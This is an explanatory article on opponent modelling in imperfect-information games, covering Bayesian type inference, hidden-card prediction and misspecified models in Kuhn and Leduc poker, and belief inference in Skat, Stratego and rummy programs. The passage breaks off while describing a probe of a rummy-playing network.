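# Opponent modelling and context inference in imperfect-information games: predicting what is hidden and choosing a policy by the prediction

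## What is hidden from a player, and what is it worth to know?

In an imperfect-information game, the players do not see everything that has happened. Poker is the usual example in research, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Opponent modelling is the attempt to infer what one cannot observe about other players from what they do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes some of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or its class of behaviour. An agent that predicts the class can switch to a strategy it already knows to work well against that class.

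A hand of poker is one deal, from the shuffle to the award of the pot, which is the money bet so far. Players take turns, and each may fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise it. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot and nobody shows a card. If two or more players stay to the end, they turn over their cards in a showdown, and the best cards win. Players call the two-player form "heads-up".

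At each decision, a player knows the public cards, the betting so far and their own cards. The game states that fit this knowledge differ only in the other players' cards, and together they form one information set. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action at each information set. These probabilities must be the same for every state in the set, because the player cannot tell the states apart.

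Poker sessions run to hundreds or thousands of hands between the same people. Good players use what they have seen in earlier hands, but programs mostly have not done so. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) observe in *AlphaExploitem* that the leading equilibrium-based poker programs use only the cards and betting of the current hand to make decisions.

### The deal, the opponent's policy and the context

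The deal is the most familiar unknown, and in one respect the easiest. A shuffled deck has known probabilities, and each hand starts afresh.

The opponent's policy is a separate unknown, and it lasts from one hand to the next. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) modelled the chances of the cards separately from uncertainty about how the opponent plays. They assumed that the opponent's policy never changes, but acknowledged that this is unrealistic. When an opponent may be following one of several known policies, the label for the one they are following is called the opponent's type.

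A third unknown is the context, the conditions that determine which policy works best at the moment. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a label for "which strategic logic is currently in effect". Its examples include how opponents are currently adapting and the current phase of a player's reputation. The context is separate from the cards and chips, but it changes what each action is worth, and it can shift during play. At a table of six, it might be the mix of styles among the other five players. In heads-up play against an opponent who never changes, context and type are the same.

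A player gets evidence about all of these from the same few observations. A showdown reveals the opponent's cards, so the player can match them to every action in the hand, but after a fold the player has only the actions to learn from.

### Two small games

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The rules come from Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, which dates from 1950. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes 1 chip and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. There is at most one bet, of 1 chip, and a hand can go in five ways:

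| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass (fold) | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet (call) | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass (fold) | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet (call) | | higher card wins 2 |

Southey and colleagues devised Leduc hold'em as a manageable version of Texas hold'em. The deck has six cards, two each of jack, queen and king. Each player antes 1 and receives one private card. There are two betting rounds, with raises fixed at 2 in the first and 4 in the second, and a public card is revealed between them. At a showdown, a player whose private card pairs the public card wins. If neither player has a pair, the higher private card wins.

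In Kuhn poker, a fold leaves the opponent's card hidden. Hoehn (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game*, calculated that 11 hands in 27 end in a fold when both players use standard equilibrium policies. Sometimes the hidden card can be deduced. If the first player bets with the jack and the second folds, the second player must hold the queen or the king. Folding a king makes no sense because it cannot lose, so the card must be the queen. Hoehn's modelling method relies on this deduction, which fails against an opponent who folds everything, including kings. Inferring the hidden card therefore depends on correct assumptions about the opponent's policy.

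### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy earns on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

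The value of Kuhn poker to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand, because acting first is a disadvantage. Players alternate seats, so an equilibrium policy guarantees an expected result of at least zero over a match. The first player has a family of equilibrium policies, one for each number α between 0 and 1/3. This player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α. With a queen, the first player always passes, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3. The second player has only one equilibrium policy, which is to always bet or call with the king, bluff with the jack one time in three after a pass, and call a bet with the queen one time in three.

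In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how much less it earns against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy guarantees. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

Equilibrium play is safe, but it can win less than a strategy chosen for a particular opponent, as Hoehn illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, this wins, loses and draws equally often, for an average score of zero, while always playing paper would win every round. Southey and colleagues call equilibrium play a pessimistic viewpoint because it prepares for a perfect opponent, when neither people nor programs are perfect.

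### What equilibrium play leaves on the table

Take a second player in Kuhn poker who never bets and never calls. A first player who always bets wins the ante every time, which is 1 chip a hand. The equilibrium policy with α = 1/3 does much worse:

- With the jack it bets a third of the time and wins 1. Otherwise it passes, the opponent passes, and the jack loses 1 at the showdown. The average is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.
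- With the queen it passes and goes to a showdown against a jack or a king, equally often, for an average of 0.
- With the king it bets and wins 1.

The three cards are equally likely, so the policy earns (−1/3 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/9 of a chip a hand, and gives up the other 7/9. For other members of the family the figure is 2α/3, so the equilibrium that never bluffs wins nothing at all from this seat. (Murgoci and colleagues print 0.0667 for the match-up. That is the value for α = 0.1, although they name 1/3 as their choice.)

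Real opponents seldom fold everything, but poker players do classify one another by style, based on how many hands they enter and how often they raise when they could call. A nit plays few hands and takes few risks. A calling station calls almost anything and rarely raises. A maniac raises nearly all the time. Murgoci and colleagues wrote simple fixed policies for these styles in both small games. In Kuhn poker, their nit bets and calls only with the king. The maniac also bets every jack and calls with every queen. The calling station bets only kings but also calls with every queen and many jacks.

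The table gives winnings in chips per hand, averaged over the two seats. The Leduc figures and the best-response figures come from Murgoci and colleagues. The Kuhn equilibrium figures follow from the rules with α = 1/3.

| Opponent | Kuhn, equilibrium | Kuhn, best response | Leduc, equilibrium | Leduc, best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | 0.222 | 1.000 | 0.579 | 1.093 |
| Calling station | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.639 | 1.467 |
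| Nit | 0 | 0.250 | 0.032 | 0.604 |
| Maniac | 0 | 0.250 | 0.366 | 2.366 |

In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium policy gains exactly zero beyond the value of the game against the nit and the maniac, because neither ever makes a play that is bad against every opponent, such as calling with a jack or folding a king. The nit bluffs and calls too rarely, and the maniac does both too often. Hoehn sets out the general result, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Against an equilibrium policy, any mixture of plays that belong to some equilibrium earns exactly the value of the game, so a player loses nothing by mixing them in the wrong proportions. The folder and the calling station do make plays that are bad against every opponent, and an equilibrium policy profits from some of those without looking for them.

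To profit from the nit or the maniac, a player has to deviate from equilibrium, and the right deviation depends on which of them the player faces. The counter to the nit bluffs with every jack and folds every queen to a bet, while the counter to the maniac never bluffs and calls with every queen. Each wins 1/4 of a chip a hand against its intended opponent. Against the other opponent, the counter to the nit loses 1/3 of a chip a hand and the counter to the maniac loses 1/6. If these are the only two possible opponents, a player should prefer the counter to the nit over equilibrium only when they believe the probability of facing the nit is above 4/7.

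Win rates in larger games use different units, based on the big blind, which is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. They are given either in big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100) or in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h), and 10 mbb/h equals 1 BB/100. For scale, a heads-up player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, which averages 750 mbb/h, or 75 BB/100.

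A fixed strategy also misses winnings in full-sized poker. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) tested players at heads-up Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, against imitations of programs from a 2010 computer poker competition. Against four of these imitations, a fixed approximate equilibrium won 368.7 mbb/h, while an agent that chose among four prepared policies as it played won 732.5. This test favoured the agent, since each of its policies was a response to one of the four opponents. Against imitations of all thirteen programs, the equilibrium won 174.3 and the agent 292.9.

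### Modelling the opponent, or only one's own results

An agent can model an opponent explicitly or implicitly. Explicit modelling estimates the opponent's policy, that is, how likely each action is in each situation, and then works out a response. Implicit modelling starts with a portfolio, a fixed set of policies, and estimates only how well each one does against the current opponent. In Kuhn poker, an explicit modeller in the first seat needs to estimate only how often a sensible opponent bluffs with the jack and how often they call with the queen. An implicit modeller would try several counter-strategies and track the results of each.

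Hoehn compared explicit and implicit modelling in short matches of Kuhn poker and found explicit modelling better, though with signs that the order might reverse in large games, where an explicit model has far more to estimate. Bard and colleagues count about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in heads-up Texas hold'em with fixed bets, and a single hand reaches only a few of them. An implicit model with a portfolio of four policies has only four numbers to estimate, however large the game. This matters because data are scarce. Southey and colleagues expect no more than two or three hundred hands against a human opponent. The forum post *Simplified Poker* describes a class tournament under Kuhn's rules with only 50 hands per match, 25 in each seat, and reports that a program could still do much better than equilibrium against the other entrants.

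Explicit models have their own advantages. Albrecht and Stone note that a person can inspect one and that different planning methods can use the same one. Predicting an opponent's type falls between the extremes. It makes an explicit claim about the opponent, but the claim is a choice from a short list, and the player can prepare a policy for each entry in advance.

An agent built this way observes actions and the occasional showdown, infers a type or context, chooses a policy, and collects the return. Xia and colleagues repeat this loop every round. A player receives a prediction of the context, plays the policy kept for that context, then learns the true context and updates the policy for it. The other agents are compared with an oracle, which knows the true context beforehand and so skips the inference. A wrong inference lowers the return only if it leads the agent to choose a worse policy.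 Confusing two slightly different nits doesn't matter if the same counter is best against both, but mistaking the Kuhn nit for the maniac turns a gain of 1/4 of a chip a hand into a loss of 1/6.

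## How is an opponent's type inferred when many hands end unseen?

Suppose a player knows that the opponent is either the nit or the maniac, but not which. The player can give each type a probability and revise it after every hand with Bayes' rule. Let P(θ) be the probability of type θ before a hand, and let L(H | θ) be the likelihood, which is the probability that type θ would produce what the player saw in hand H. The revised probability is

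P(θ | H) = P(θ) × L(H | θ) ÷ [Σ P(θ′) × L(H | θ′)]

where the sum runs over every type on the list. The first probability is the prior. The revised one is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next hand.

The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced the idea of a list of types in 1967. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) applies Bayes' rule to such a list in games where everyone sees every state and action. Inferring a type in poker takes one more step, because the opponent's action probabilities depend on cards that may stay hidden.

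Southey and colleagues worked out the likelihood for both kinds of ending. After a showdown, the player multiplies together the probabilities that the type gives to each of the opponent's actions, with the cards shown. After a fold, the player does the same for every set of cards the opponent could hold and adds up the results:

- Showdown: L(H | θ) ∝ Π θ(bᵢ | zᵢ, D)
- Fold: L(H | θ) ∝ Σ over D of Π θ(bᵢ | zᵢ, D)

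Here bᵢ is the opponent's i-th action, zᵢ is the public cards and betting at that point, and D is the opponent's private cards. The likelihood also includes the probabilities of the deal and of the player's own actions, but these are the same for every type, so they cancel out.

### A queen, a pass and a bet

In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The nit bets only with the king, so it bets with probability 1/2. The maniac bets with either card, so it bets with probability 1. If the two types were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the opponent is the maniac is now (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

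What the player does next determines whether the estimate stays there:

| What the player sees | Likelihood, nit | Likelihood, maniac | Probability of maniac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent passes and shows the jack | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent bets, player folds | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opponent bets, player calls and sees the king | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opponent bets, player calls and sees the jack | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

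A pass rules out the maniac. If the opponent bets and shows a king, the probability that they are the maniac returns to 1/2, because both types bet every king. After a bet, only a jack can distinguish the types, and a player who folds never learns whether the opponent held it. Calling is also the better play here. After the bet, the opponent has a 1/3 chance of holding the jack, so calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average, compared with one chip for folding.

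Some hands give no evidence of the opponent's type. If the first player holds the jack and passes, the opponent has the queen or the king, and both types pass with the queen and bet with the king. If the first player bets with the jack instead, the nit folds a queen and the maniac calls with it.

Albrecht and colleagues extend a classic convergence result to this method. The agent's predictions eventually become correct if the opponent keeps a single type, that type is on the list, and the prior gives every listed type a nonzero probability. The agent may still never learn the type. In one of their examples, two types cooperate for as long as the agent does. After the agent defects, one type turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that never defects cannot tell them apart, although it predicts both perfectly. The process is often fast when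 the list includes the true type or a similar one, and Albrecht and Stone note that a few observations can then be enough.

### When the strategy is a set of unknown numbers

A player can treat the opponent's action probabilities as unknown and put a prior over them instead of listing types. The usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per action, and these parameters work like counts of past actions. Southey and colleagues used Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) for fold, call and raise, which gives each an average probability of 1/3. After the player sees one raise in that situation, the parameters become (2, 2, 3) and the estimate for raising becomes 3/7. If players always saw each other's cards, they could keep one set of counts for each information set and update it after every hand.

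When the opponent's card stays hidden, the player doesn't know which card's betting count to raise. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) illustrates this with a small game. The opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and makes a big or a small bet, while the player always holds a queen. Suppose the prior counts are 10 big bets and 3 small ones with the king, and 4 big bets and 9 small ones with the jack. The estimated probability of a big bet with the jack is then 4/13, or 0.308. If the opponent now bets big and shows the jack, the estimate rises to 5/14, or 0.357. If the card stays hidden, it rises only to 0.322, because the bet came from the king with probability 10/14, which would leave the estimate unchanged, and from the jack with probability 4/14, which would raise it to 0.357.

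After that one hidden hand, the posterior is a weighted mixture of two Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one, with one for each card the opponent could have held. Each further hidden hand adds terms to the mixture, because there are more ways to divide the opponent's big bets between king and jack. The number of terms grows only polynomially with the number of hands, but exponentially with the number of private cards and actions.

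A simpler correction, which Hoehn tried, estimates the missing counts from the probabilities of the deal. Suppose the first player bets with a king four times, and the opponent calls three times, showing the queen each time, and folds once. The opponent should hold the queen in about two of those four hands, so the estimated number of folded queens is 2 − 3 = −1. Hoehn's method replaces a negative count with zero. Another simple correction divides unseen actions among the possible cards in proportion to how likely each card is. With 30 actions of one kind and 20 of another, it estimates that the opponent takes the first action 3/5 of the time with every card, strong or weak, so the model loses any link between the opponent's cards and actions.

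Ganzfried and Sun also tested how much a player gains from seeing only the opponent's actions, never the opponent's card. All prior counts were 2. After 25 hands, a player using their full calculation broke even, as it had before the first hand. Equilibrium play lost 0.375 dollars a hand, and a player who knew the opponent's strategy won 0.498. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that an algorithm must see some private cards to learn anything beyond its prior.

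That conclusion is too broad because it depends on the symmetry of the test. The prior treats the king and the jack identically, and the player always holds the same card. Each big bet is equally likely to come from either card, so the best reply stays the same however many big bets the player sees. In the Kuhn example, however, a bet is informative even if the card stays hidden, because the two types bet at different overall rates.

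### Three ways to respond to an uncertain model

A posterior still leaves the choice of what to play. Southey and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2005, compared three responses:

- **Bayesian best response** maximises expected winnings over the whole posterior.
- **Max a posteriori response** finds the most probable strategy and plays the best response to it alone.
- **Thompson's response** draws one strategy at random, with the posterior probabilities as weights, and plays the best response to that.

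If the maniac has a probability of 2/3, the second method always plays the counter to the maniac, while the third plays the counter to the nit one time in three. The first method can produce a policy that differs from both counters. For example, if the second player in Kuhn poker thinks the two types are equally likely, the best reply is to call a bet with the queen, as against the maniac, and to bluff with the jack after a pass, as against the nit.

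Ganzfried and Sun prove that any policy earns the same against a distribution of strategies as against their average. This simplifies the first method, because a player needs only the average strategy and a best response to it. In a game where the opponent acts several times in a hand, the player must average over whole sequences of actions, because averaging each decision separately gives a different strategy.

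The exact average is hard to compute, so Southey and colleagues approximated it. Before each match they drew 1,000 strategies from the prior, and during the match they updated only the probabilities of those 1,000. They ran 1,000 matches of 200 hands in Leduc hold'em. The opponents were an exact equilibrium player, strategies drawn from the same prior, and Vexbot, a program that modelled its opponents from observed frequencies.

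All three Bayesian methods finished ahead of Vexbot against opponents whose strategies were drawn from the prior. The second and third methods reached a steady winning rate within ten hands, while the first took longer. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this was the most favourable test possible, because the opponents came from the distribution that the agent assumed.

No player can win on average against the equilibrium player. The three methods behaved almost identically against it because, in fewer than 20 hands, one of the 1,000 strategies had nearly all the probability. Vexbot did slightly worse. It could wrongly estimate that its opponent always held a winning hand, and then it folded so often that it never saw the showdowns that would have corrected the estimate.

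In Texas hold'em, a player almost never meets the same information set twice, so keeping separate counts for each one is useless. Southey and colleagues instead used a ten-parameter prior set by an expert. Five parameters described the opponent, such as how often it bluffed relative to equilibrium, and five described what the opponent believed about the player. Over 280 matches of 200 hands, Thompson's response performed about as well as Vexbot, and slightly better late in the match.

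Twenty hands are too few to determine a player's whole strategy in Leduc poker. The posterior settled within twenty hands because it covered only 1,000 candidate strategies, and the true strategy was almost certainly not among them.

### Does the model ever reach the truth?

In *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) calls an algorithm consistent if the model it forms after each round approaches the opponent's fixed strategy as the number of rounds grows without limit. Ganzfried shows with two counterexamples in rock-paper-scissors that Bayesian best response with a fixed sample of strategies is not consistent.

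In the first case, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The three sampled strategies are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The model is a weighted average of these, so its probability for rock can never exceed 0.5, even after a million rounds.

In the second, the truth lies within reach. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the samples are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), whose plain average is exactly the opponent's strategy. After t rounds the opponent has played each move about t/3 times, so the likelihoods of the three samples are roughly

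- (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4)^(t/3) = 0.032^(t/3)
- (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1)^(t/3) = 0.018^(t/3)
- (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5)^(t/3) = 0.030^(t/3)

The first is the largest, and its lead grows exponentially. With 100 of each move, it has about 99.8% of the probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each single sample produced the data, not the mixture of samples that fits best.

Neither failure lowers the player's payoff in these games. In the first, the player still correctly chooses paper based on the best sample. In the second, the player throws scissors every time and expects to win 0.2 a round, but breaks even, as any policy does against a uniform opponent. An opponent who adapted could easily exploit a player who always throws scissors.

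Ganzfried's remedy is to search over all strategies instead of a sample. The difficulty is that the probability of a line of play is a product of several action probabilities, and a hidden card turns the likelihood into a sum of such products, which is awkward to maximise. The sequence form avoids this by using a different set of variables. For each sequence r of the opponent's own actions, y_r is the product of the opponent's probabilities along it. The probability of any observation is then a plain weighted sum of these variables. The algorithm solves

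maximise Σ (α_r − 1) log y_r + Σₜ log(Σ q_r y_r), subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0

The first term comes from the Dirichlet prior, with parameters α_r. The second adds one logarithm for each hand t, and its inner sum runs over the sequences that fit what the player saw, with weights q_r set by the deal probabilities. For example, if the player bets a king in Kuhn poker and the opponent folds, the inner sum is half the probability of folding a queen plus half the probability of folding a jack. The constraint Fy = f ensures that the variables describe a valid strategy, in which the empty sequence has probability 1 and the continuations at each information set add up to the probability of reaching it.

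When every α_r is at least 1, the objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Ganzfried solves it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that improves the objective and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. The solution is the opponent's most probable strategy rather than the average one, so a response to it can earn slightly less than a true Bayesian best response while data are scarce.

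The paper's first version asserted that this algorithm is consistent without further conditions. A revision in October 2026 added two conditions. First, the player must have a set of strategies whose combined observations fit only one opponent strategy. Second, the player must keep using each strategy in that set, with a frequency that does not approach zero.

Kuhn poker satisfies the first condition. Suppose the first player always passes and records how often the opponent bets against each card the player holds. Each of these rates is the average of the opponent's betting rates with the other two cards. When the player holds the queen, for example, it is the average of the rates for the jack and king. The three cards give three equations in three unknowns, so the player can solve for the opponent's betting rate with each card without ever seeing the opponent's card. In Ganzfried and Sun's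 game, the player always holds the queen and so has only one equation.

The second condition is harder to meet in practice, because a player who wants to win has no reason to keep experimenting. One best response to the maniac is to pass with every card in the first seat. A player who does that never sees how the opponent answers a bet, and so would never discover an opponent who folds too much. Ganzfried notes that neither playing the best response to the current model nor visiting all the opponent's information sets guarantees enough information.

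The Kuhn experiment used 3,000 hands against each of 100 opponents drawn at random from a prior with all parameters equal to 2. Each sampling method had ten strategies. The figures are expected winnings in chips per hand from the first seat, at the end of the match.

| Policy | Winnings |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's algorithm | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response, 10 samples | 0.557 |
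| Thompson's response, 10 samples | 0.547 |
| Max a posteriori response, 10 samples | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium policy for each opponent | 0.173 |

Ganzfried's algorithm overtook the others within the first hundred hands, but the inconsistent methods also did well. Bayesian best response with only ten samples recovered about 95% of the 0.403-chip gap between equilibrium and the best response, and Ganzfried's algorithm recovered about 99%. Many different models lead to the same best response in such a small game. The opponents were also very weak, since a strategy drawn from this prior folds half its kings on average. Ganzfried expects the method to scale to larger games but tested it only on Kuhn poker, and the problem would no longer be convex with more than two players.

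### When the true opponent is not on the list

A fixed sample is a list of types that almost always omits the real one. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and they know where its posterior goes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the basic case, following a 1966 theorem by Berk. An agent considers only A and B possible when the truth is C. The agent does not remain unsure, but becomes certain of whichever is closer to C. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

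D(C ‖ A) = Σ C(x) log [C(x) ÷ A(x)]

This is how much higher the data's log-probability is under the truth than under A, on average, when the data come from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much larger families of models. The second rock-paper-scissors example is a case of the result, since (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is the sample closest to the uniform strategy.

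High confidence in one type therefore doesn't show that the list of types is adequate. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers an observer who believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both models are equally bad, but the observer can still become strongly convinced of one. Each head multiplies the odds on the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, would bring the odds to about a million to one.

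In poker, hidden cards can also influence which wrong type the inference favours. Suppose the two Kuhn types are softened so that no action is impossible for either. The nit now bluffs with 5% of its jacks and calls with 5% of its queens, while the maniac does each 95% of the time. The real opponent does each half the time, midway between the two types.

Suppose the first player holds the queen, passes, and folds to any bet. In four typical hands, this opponent passes once and bets three times. The pass shows a jack and multiplies the odds on the nit by 19. Each bet lowers the odds less sharply, multiplying them by 0.54, because the hidden card could be a king, which the nit would also bet. Together, the four hands nearly triple the odds on the nit. If the player had called the three bets, two would typically have shown a king and left the odds unchanged. The third would have shown a jack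 and divided the odds by 19, cancelling the effect of the pass.

The belief then sustains itself, because the counter to the nit folds every queen to a bet. Suppose the player also passes every king, which earns as much as betting it if the opponent is a nit. The jack and king hands then favour neither type on average, and the posterior drifts towards certainty that the opponent is a nit. Against this opponent, the counter to the nit loses 1/6 of a chip a hand from the first seat, whereas equilibrium play would lose 1/18 and the counter to the maniac would break even. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows more generally that the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth, where closeness depends on how often the learner has taken each action.

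Types that give some actions zero probability fail more obviously. Albrecht and colleagues describe an opponent who chooses at random each round between a type that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, both types have probability zero, and updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The original nit and maniac would have the same problem with an opponent who passes a jack in one hand and bluffs with one in the next. An opponent who changes style partway through a match can also cause it.

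Making the types less rigid is a partial remedy. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2019) allow each type to contain continuous parameters and estimate them during play along with each type's probability. They found that updating the parameters of a single type after each observation can be enough for good performance. In Kuhn poker, one type with adjustable bluffing and calling rates would cover the nit, the maniac and everyone between them.

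Another remedy is to test whether each type plausibly explains the observed actions, because Bayes' rule only compares types with one another and can't show that all of them are poor. Albrecht and colleagues give an agent a statistical test for this and report that it is highly accurate and takes little computation. But their model assumes that the agent sees every state. A poker player would also have to run the test on folded hands, where a bluff with a jack looks the same as a bet with a king.

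## How are hidden cards predicted, and does the prediction reach the decision?

A player who has some idea of the opponent's policy can use it to estimate the cards in the current hand. The calculation uses the same products as the likelihood of a folded hand, but the player compares them with one another instead of adding them up:

P(D | H, θ) ∝ P(D) × Π θ(bᵢ | zᵢ, D)

As before, D is the opponent's private cards, and the product runs over the opponent's actions in hand H. P(D) is the probability that the opponent was dealt D, given the cards the player can see. The player computes the right-hand side for every possible D and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1.

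In the earlier hand of Kuhn poker, the first player holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. A bet from the nit always means a king, while a bet from the maniac leaves the probability of a king at 1/2. The two types were equally likely before the bet, which raised the probability that the opponent is a maniac to 2/3. The probability of a king is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The player has to use the updated type probabilities, because the original even odds would give 3/4.

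Since a call wins or loses 2 chips and a fold loses 1, calling is better when the probability of a king is below 3/4.

| Assumed opponent | Probability of king | Average from calling | From folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nit | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Equilibrium player | 3/4 | −1 | −1 |
| Nit or maniac, equally likely before the hand | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Maniac | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |

A wrong model of the opponent leads to misreading their cards. Someone who mistakes the maniac for the nit folds here and gives up one chip on average. The opposite mistake leads to a call that loses one chip more than necessary.

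### Weighing sampled deals

In Kuhn poker, the opponent's hidden card can be only one of two. In Skat, a German card game for three players, up to 2.8 billion states can fit what a player knows before card play begins. Each player gets ten cards from a deck of 32, and the remaining two lie face down. After an auction, one player, the soloist, plays against the other two. In each trick, every player puts down a card, and the best card wins all three.

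Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues (2019) applied the formula with two approximations in *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games*. They did not know the other players' policies, so they trained neural networks on human games to predict what a typical player would do at each stage. Instead of listing every deal, they sampled 20,000 that fitted the visible cards. The program weighted each deal by the product of the probabilities that the networks gave to the other players' actions so far. If the auction ended before a player reached their limit, the program added up the probabilities of all the higher limits that player might have had.

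An earlier method had a network estimate each card's location separately and multiplied the estimates, so it can't represent a hand that probably contains one of the two black jacks but not both. The policy-based method can represent such a hand because it weighs whole deals. It also gave the true deal more weight than the earlier methods did.

To test whether this improved play, Rebstock and colleagues put the methods into Kermit, the leading Skat program at the time. The versions played 5,000 matches in each of three kinds of game. The soloist needs at least 61 of the 120 card points to win suit and grand games, and must lose every trick to win null games. The table gives each version's lead, in tournament points per game, over the one that estimated each card separately.

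| Version of Kermit | Suit | Grand | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based, 20,000 deals | 2.32 | 0.64 (not significant) | 1.57 |
| Policy-based, 100,000 deals | 2.86 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| Cheating: knows the true deal | −3.25 | −8.49 | 9.82 |

Inference clearly helped. A version without inference lost to the policy-based one by 10.43 points a game in suit games, 3.55 in grand games and 6.33 in null games. But the cheating version, which had a perfect prediction, lost to a version with imperfect predictions in two of the three kinds of game.

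Rebstock and colleagues do not explain this result. A likely reason is that Kermit evaluates each sampled deal as if all the players could see every hand. It normally looks for a card that does well across many deals, but when it is given only the true deal, it plans against opponents who also know every hand and may reject plays that would work against real opponents.

### A belief network for Stratego

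Random samples are less likely to include a state close to the true one as the number of possible states grows. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego better than the best humans. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 games to 1 with 4 draws. Ataraxos uses a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, instead of drawing random arrangements and weighting them.

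Sokota and colleagues first trained the program by having it play against itself. They then trained the belief network on games between copies of the finished program, using the true arrangement of the pieces as the training target. The network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time from what one player can see, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. For example, after predicting that the flag is in a corner, it can assign a higher probability to bombs on the adjacent squares.

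Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the belief network. It tries each candidate move in these positions, plays on for 40 moves with its own policy on both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best, while keeping it close to the original, and samples its move from the updated policy.

The Elo ratings of different versions give a rough idea of how much the predictions contribute:

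| Version | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search, with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search, with the learned belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

The learned beliefs added 70 points, although the intervals overlap slightly. On the usual Elo scale, a 70-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 60%. How the program chose moves from its beliefs mattered more. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the original policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below the version with no search. They attribute this to the search overfitting to quirks of the program's own play.

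The belief network models how Ataraxos itself plays, whoever the opponent is, so the program interprets Niemeijer's moves as if a copy of itself had made them. It resembles a Kuhn player who assumes an equilibrium opponent and would suspect a bluff one time in four even from the nit. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar styles. Ataraxos did not adapt during the match, and Niemeijer, who knew this, had 20 games to find a weakness. The result suggests that a fixed model can be enough to win at the highest level, but it does not show that such a model wins as much as possible against a weaker or more predictable opponent.

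### Looking for hidden cards inside a trained network

A program can also learn to play well from wins and losses alone. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy this way for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

A network trained to win may or may not keep track of hidden information. Researchers can check by training a simple model, called a probe, to predict that information from the network's internal activations, without changing the network.

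*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) applies a probe to a program that plays two-player Indian rummy. Each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange them all into runs and sets. On each turn, a player draws either the top card of the discard pile, which the opponent can see, or a hidden card from the deck, and then discards one. Mohan trained the program first to imitate a stronger rule-based player and then by reinforcement learning against two weaker ones, but did not train it to predict the opponent's hand.

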